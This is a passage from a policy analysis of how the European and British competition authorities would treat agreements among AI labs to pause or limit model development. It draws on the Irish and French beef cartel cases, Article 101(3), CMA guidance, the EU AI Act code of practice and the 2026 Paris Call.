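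The new majority can affect mediation without passing a law. *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists its powers to investigate, negotiate spending and block nominees. Only Senate-confirmed officials can sponsor a section 708 agreement, so before voting on a nominee, senators could ask for a promise of strict supervision. Congress could also give more money to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask whether staff changes have weakened the centre's independence. A mediator should brief both parties' members of the relevant committees early and in confidence, because they may otherwise learn about the talks through a subpoena.

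WilmerHale also advises companies to check that any voluntary commitment is consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is awkward for labs that want to pace their development. If an executive tells a Senate committee that no lab can slow down alone, subscribers suing the lab can quote that testimony when the lab tells a judge that it delayed its model independently. Democrats gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so a lab that relied on assurances from the previous attorneys general should ask the new ones.

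The table shows which forms of mediation need Congress and which could outlast the administration, whose term ends in January 2029.

| Role | Form | Does it need a new law? | Can the next administration end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | A chair whom the president or an agency appoints | No | Yes, unless a statute protects the chair's term |
| Enable | A business review letter or policy statement | No | Yes |
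| Enable | Registration of joint research | No | No, for the conduct it covers |
| Enable | A waiver such as S. 5105 | Yes | Only with Congress, though the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a particular delay |
| Convene, enable and oversee | A section 708 agreement | No | Yes, through the sponsor or the Attorney General |
| Oversee | Evaluators under contract to the labs | No | No, but the labs might |

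Under the timetable given earlier, a section 708 agreement would take effect in spring 2027 and could run until 2032, more than three years into the next presidency. If one party negotiated it alone, a later president from the other party would have little reason to keep it. The sponsor could make the agreement less likely to be dropped by involving members of both parties before it is signed and by publishing regular figures on the tests run, the models withheld and the length of each delay. Those figures would give a new president some evidence to help decide whether to keep it.

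## Dealing with competition law outside the United States

A US waiver binds only American courts and enforcers, but the labs sell the same models worldwide. If Congress passed S. 5105 and the four labs paused under it, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, could still fine them for the pause. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could do the same in Britain, which has had a separate competition regime since Brexit, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

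The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has rejected the argument that an exemption from American antitrust law also protects companies from EU law. In 1984 the Commission fined wood pulp producers for coordinating their prices. Some were American and belonged to an export association that the Webb-Pomerene Act exempted from US antitrust law. In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), the Court held that the Act allowed export cartels but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both laws. It also held that EU law applied because the producers had carried out their agreement in Europe, regardless of where they had made it. The Court later annulled most of the Commission's findings for lack of proof, but it did not reverse either holding.

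The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a lab with sales of $65 billion, the limit would be $6.5 billion, more than thirty times the $180 million award in the earlier example of an American class action. Actual fines are usually far below the limit. European customers can also sue, though generally only for what they lost.

### Article 101 and its exception

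Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit production, technical development or investment. Agreement E (the compute cap or pause) fits this wording closely, because a cap on computing power limits investment and a pause limits technical development.

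The Commission enforced this part of the ban in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their technical cooperation were lawful.

If an agreement restricts competition by object, the authority does not have to prove that it harmed anyone. This resembles the American per se rule, but in Europe the companies can still defend the agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove that it meets all four of the article's conditions. The table applies these conditions to agreement E and to the milder form of agreement D (the capability checkpoint), in which each lab holds back only its own failed models.

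| Condition in Article 101(3) | Agreement D | Agreement E |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | Likely, if the test reliably identifies dangerous models | Doubtful, because the labs would have to count an avoided accident as progress |
| Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit | Likely, since customers get safer models | Doubtful, since customers certainly lose improvements and may gain protection |
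| The restriction is indispensable | Uncertain, because a lab might hold back its own model without an agreement | Difficult, unless safeguards on individual models cannot contain the danger |
| The companies still compete on a substantial part of the products | Yes | Partly, since they still compete on the price and service of existing models |

Agreement D has a good precedent. In 1999 the Commission accepted an agreement among the makers of more than 90% of Europe's washing machines to stop making or importing the least efficient ones. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was over seven times the extra cost to buyers, and the makers still competed on price and brand. The labs would find such an estimate harder to produce, because nobody can observe the accidents an agreement prevents, whereas buyers of efficient machines could see the saving on their electricity bills.

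According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 2 April 2003* (2003) on French beef, Article 101 does not apply if national legislation requires the anticompetitive conduct or creates a legal framework that leaves no room for competition. An EU member state's statute ordering every lab to stop training after a failed test would probably meet this standard. The wood pulp ruling suggests that an American statute might help too, but the Court has not decided that. A mediator's invitation would certainly not be enough, as two cases about beef show.

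### The Irish beef case

In the late 1990s Ireland had more capacity for slaughtering and boning cattle than it needed. A 1998 study requested jointly by the government and the industry recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. The next year a task force appointed by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions and proposed a fund to compensate the companies that left. In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the recommendations.

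The European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) describes the plan, under which some companies would pay others to leave the industry, removing about 25% of its capacity, or 420,000 cattle a year. Those leaving would put their plants out of use, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and stay out of the Irish market for two. Those remaining would fund the payments through a levy of €2 per animal up to their usual numbers and €11 per animal beyond that.

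BIDS sent its plan to the Irish Competition Authority, which objected and in June 2003 asked the High Court to block the plan. The High Court refused in 2006. It found that the plan did not breach the ban, although it would have failed the four conditions. The authority appealed, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the plan restricted competition by object.

The Court ruled in November 2008 that the agreement had the object of restricting competition. BIDS had argued that it was rescuing an industry in crisis, but the Court held that good intentions do not affect whether the ban applies and count only under the exception. It also held that each company must decide its policy independently, and that the time limits on the restrictions did not change their purpose. The Court mentioned the study and the task force in its account of the facts but gave them no weight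 in its reasoning. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions.

In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009), the Supreme Court of Ireland sent the case back to the High Court to consider the exception. According to the CCPC's *Beef Industry Development Society investigation* (2011), BIDS gave up its claim to the exception in 2011, before the High Court had ruled, and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs. The authority had asked for an order, so BIDS paid no fine, but it spent eight years in litigation over a plan it never carried out.

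Agreement E looks worse than the Irish plan in one respect, because its pause would stop all four labs at once, while the processors that stayed in the market could still set their own prices and output, apart from the pressure of the levy. It is better in another respect, because no lab would leave the market for good. The Court also objected to the €11 levy because it discouraged companies from growing. A clause that charged North for each unit of computing power above its cap would have the same effect, even if the charge were called a contribution to safety research.

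### The French beef case

The French agriculture minister went much further than his Irish counterpart. An outbreak of mad cow disease in October 2000 had frightened consumers, and a year later slaughterhouses were paying about 20% less for old dairy and breeding cows. Farmers blockaded slaughterhouses and destroyed imported meat. They wanted the slaughterers to stop importing beef and pay a minimum price. At a meeting on 23 October 2001, the slaughterers' representatives refused.

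The minister called another meeting for the next morning. He told parliament that he wanted companies to stop buying abroad for a few weeks or months, but that "the State cannot force them to do so". By the end of the day, four farmers' federations and two slaughterers' federations had agreed to suspend imports and to apply minimum prices about 10% to 15% above the previous week's. The minister announced that he had "wished for, instigated and encouraged" the agreement. One federation's president said the minister had also promised to keep the French authorities from challenging the agreement.

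That promise did not bind the European Commission, which wrote to the French government six days after the agreement and to the federations in November. The federations replied that the agreement would end on 30 November, but they secretly continued it by word of mouth. In December, investigators searching the farmers' offices found a director's notes containing the words "writing prohibited".

In April 2003 the Commission fined the six federations a total of €16.68 million. It found that the minister had strongly encouraged the agreement, but it held the federations liable because they had remained free to refuse. It reduced the starting amount of the fine by 30% for each slaughterers' federation because the minister had put them under strong pressure. It gave the farmers' federations no such reduction, because the farmers' own protests had caused him to intervene.

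The minister's support saved the larger slaughterers' federation only €360,000. Its fine started at €3 million. The Commission added 20% for continuing in secret, then took off 30% for the minister's pressure and another 30% for the blockades, which left €1.8 million. It then cut every federation's fine by 60% because of the crisis, which brought this one down to €720,000. Without the reduction for the minister's pressure, the federation would have paid €1.08 million.

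The other five federations appealed, and the French government supported them in court. In *FNCBV v Commission* (2006), the Court of First Instance upheld the decision. It held that Article 101 applies even if national authorities knew of, authorised or encouraged the conduct, and that companies may not take over the powers of public authorities even if they think the government has done too little. But the Court raised the reduction in fines granted for the crisis from 60% to 70%, which lowered the five federations' fines from €15.96 million to €11.97 million, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court of First Instance confirms, in essence, the decision* (2006). The final appeals failed in December 2008, as the European Commission (2008) reported.

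The ruling weakens the case of labs that hope to justify a pause by pointing to slow legislation, because the federations made that argument and lost. Official encouragement gave the federations no immunity, just as it gave the oil companies none in the American case *Socony-Vacuum*. It can still reduce a fine, but the labs might not qualify. Anthropic resembles the farmers, who had sought the minister's help, because Amodei asked the US government to mediate. A company that joined reluctantly under official pressure would be more like the slaughterers and might have a better claim to a reduction.

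The import ban also matters for labs that restrict who may use a model. The Court treated dividing Europe into national markets as a very serious infringement. Labs that jointly agreed to offer a powerful model to Americans but withhold it from Europeans would be doing something similar. A checkpoint should therefore apply the same rules to vetted users in every country, except where a government's export controls prevent it.

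### What European authorities can offer

The Commission can give companies a guidance letter about an agreement that raises a new or unresolved question. It revised the procedure for these letters in 2022. In July 2025 it used the procedure for port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and for carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. A letter does not bind national courts or authorities, but the Commission will not normally fine a company that relied on it in good faith. The labs could ask for a letter on agreement D, which raises a new question.

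EU law also allows a stronger form of clearance, in which the Commission decides, in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. National courts and authorities may not contradict that decision. Companies cannot apply for such a decision, and the Commission had issued none by 2024, twenty years after it gained the power. A mediator should still raise the possibility, because a safety agreement among the world's leading AI companies would be a strong candidate.

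For agreement B (joint safety testing), the EU has a general exemption for joint research, but it is of limited use to the largest labs because competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* adds that the Commission can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that substantially restricts competition in innovation. Above the 25% limit, joint testing can still be lawful, but the labs have to assess for themselves whether it is.

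Agreement C (the voluntary standard) might fit the Commission's 2023 guidelines on environmental and social standards. A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* describes a "soft safe harbour" for such standards. The process must be open to all competitors, nobody may force a company to adopt the standard, and adopters must remain free to go beyond it. The standard must also not cause a significant rise in price or loss of quality, unless the participants' combined market share is 20% or less. The guidelines do not mention AI safety, but they define sustainability broadly enough to include resilient infrastructure.

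Britain's guidance on environmental agreements is a better model for AI safety because it combines written rules with early advice. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consulted on a draft in February 2023, according to Mondaq's *New EC Draft HBERs And UK Draft Horizontal Guidelines Shape Horizontal Agreements*, and published the final text that October. Companies can discuss a proposal informally with the CMA. If it raises no concerns, or the companies deal with those it raises, it does not expect to take action against them later, though customers can still sue. The CMA publishes a summary of its advice so that others can follow it. The environmental charity WWF used the procedure for a plan under which supermarkets would press their suppliers to set emissions targets.

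The CMA also counts benefits more generously for agreements that combat climate change. Normally, the customers affected by an agreement must receive enough of the benefit to make up for their loss. For climate agreements, the CMA counts the benefit to everyone in Britain. Suppose a two-month delay costs ten million British subscribers £2 each, or £20 million, and reduces the chance of a £50 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is £50 million. If it is spread evenly over 68 million people, the subscribers receive only about £7.4 million of it, so the agreement fails the normal test. It passes under the climate rule, which counts the full £50 million. The CMA could adopt the same rule for AI accidents and ask Britain's AI Security Institute to check the labs' estimates.

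British ministers can act faster, because the Competition Act 1998 lets the Secretary of State exempt an agreement by order for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies, and backdated the exemption to 1 March. A similar order for agreement D would protect the labs from the CMA and from private lawsuits under British competition law, but it would not protect them from competition law in France or Germany.

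### The EU code of practice

The European Union has already brought AI companies together to write safety rules. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission convened the work but appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs of the four working groups.

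Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the first meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and took written comments on each. They also held separate workshops with the model developers, which led campaign groups to complain that the companies had privileged access. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

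By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed all or part of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted the safety and security chapter but rejected those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying, while a signatory can point to the code. The Act gave the Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mediation backed by law worked here much as the earlier discussion of threats would predict. Most companies preferred a text they had helped to shape, and the one large American developer that stayed out was still bound by the Act.

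The safety chapter comes close to the milder version of agreement D. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, test its most capable models against that level, and hold back or withdraw a model that exceeds it. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission, within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Each company makes these commitments to the Commission and keeps them whatever its rivals do, so the commitments create much less risk under Article 101 than promises between competitors would.

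The code does not solve the labs' problem with pacing, because each company sets its own acceptable level of risk. South may find North's level too high and still have to compete with the models North releases. The chairs could negotiate a common level of acceptable risk in a revised code, which would reduce this problem without an agreement between the labs. But the Act gives them no power to make the four labs pause together.

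### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders, researchers and campaigners, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts test them, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage. Both groups agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, including a loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive test results in a common format.

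Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the countries that signed. Britain took part but is not on the list. The ten companies that signed include Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced. dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* found no official EU representative among the participants, so the Commission, which would judge any agreement between the labs under Article 101, has not endorsed the Call.

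The promises correspond to agreements A to C (warnings, tests and voluntary standards) and carry little risk under competition law. If Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to a pause at one of the follow-up meetings, Macron's invitation would protect them no better than the minister's invitation protected the French slaughterers.

A binding treaty would help the labs more. The Commission's guidelines generally let companies agree to obey precise requirements in binding international treaties, such as those on child labour and pollution. A treaty that set a limit on training could give the labs a similar argument. The Paris Call cannot do this because it is non-binding, a point Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports.

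European leaders have shown more interest in safe access to American models than in slowing their development. In June, days after the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the G7 summit that it was in "our mutual interest" for Europeans to use the best AI models safely (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise at the November meeting and plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

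The European Commission's competition officials and the UK's CMA do not appear to have said publicly how they would treat a joint slowdown. A mediator should therefore send both the same draft it sends to the US antitrust agencies, and ask the labs to let all the authorities discuss it with each other. If the CMA wants a shorter delay than the US agencies have approved, the labs can still change the text before they sign.
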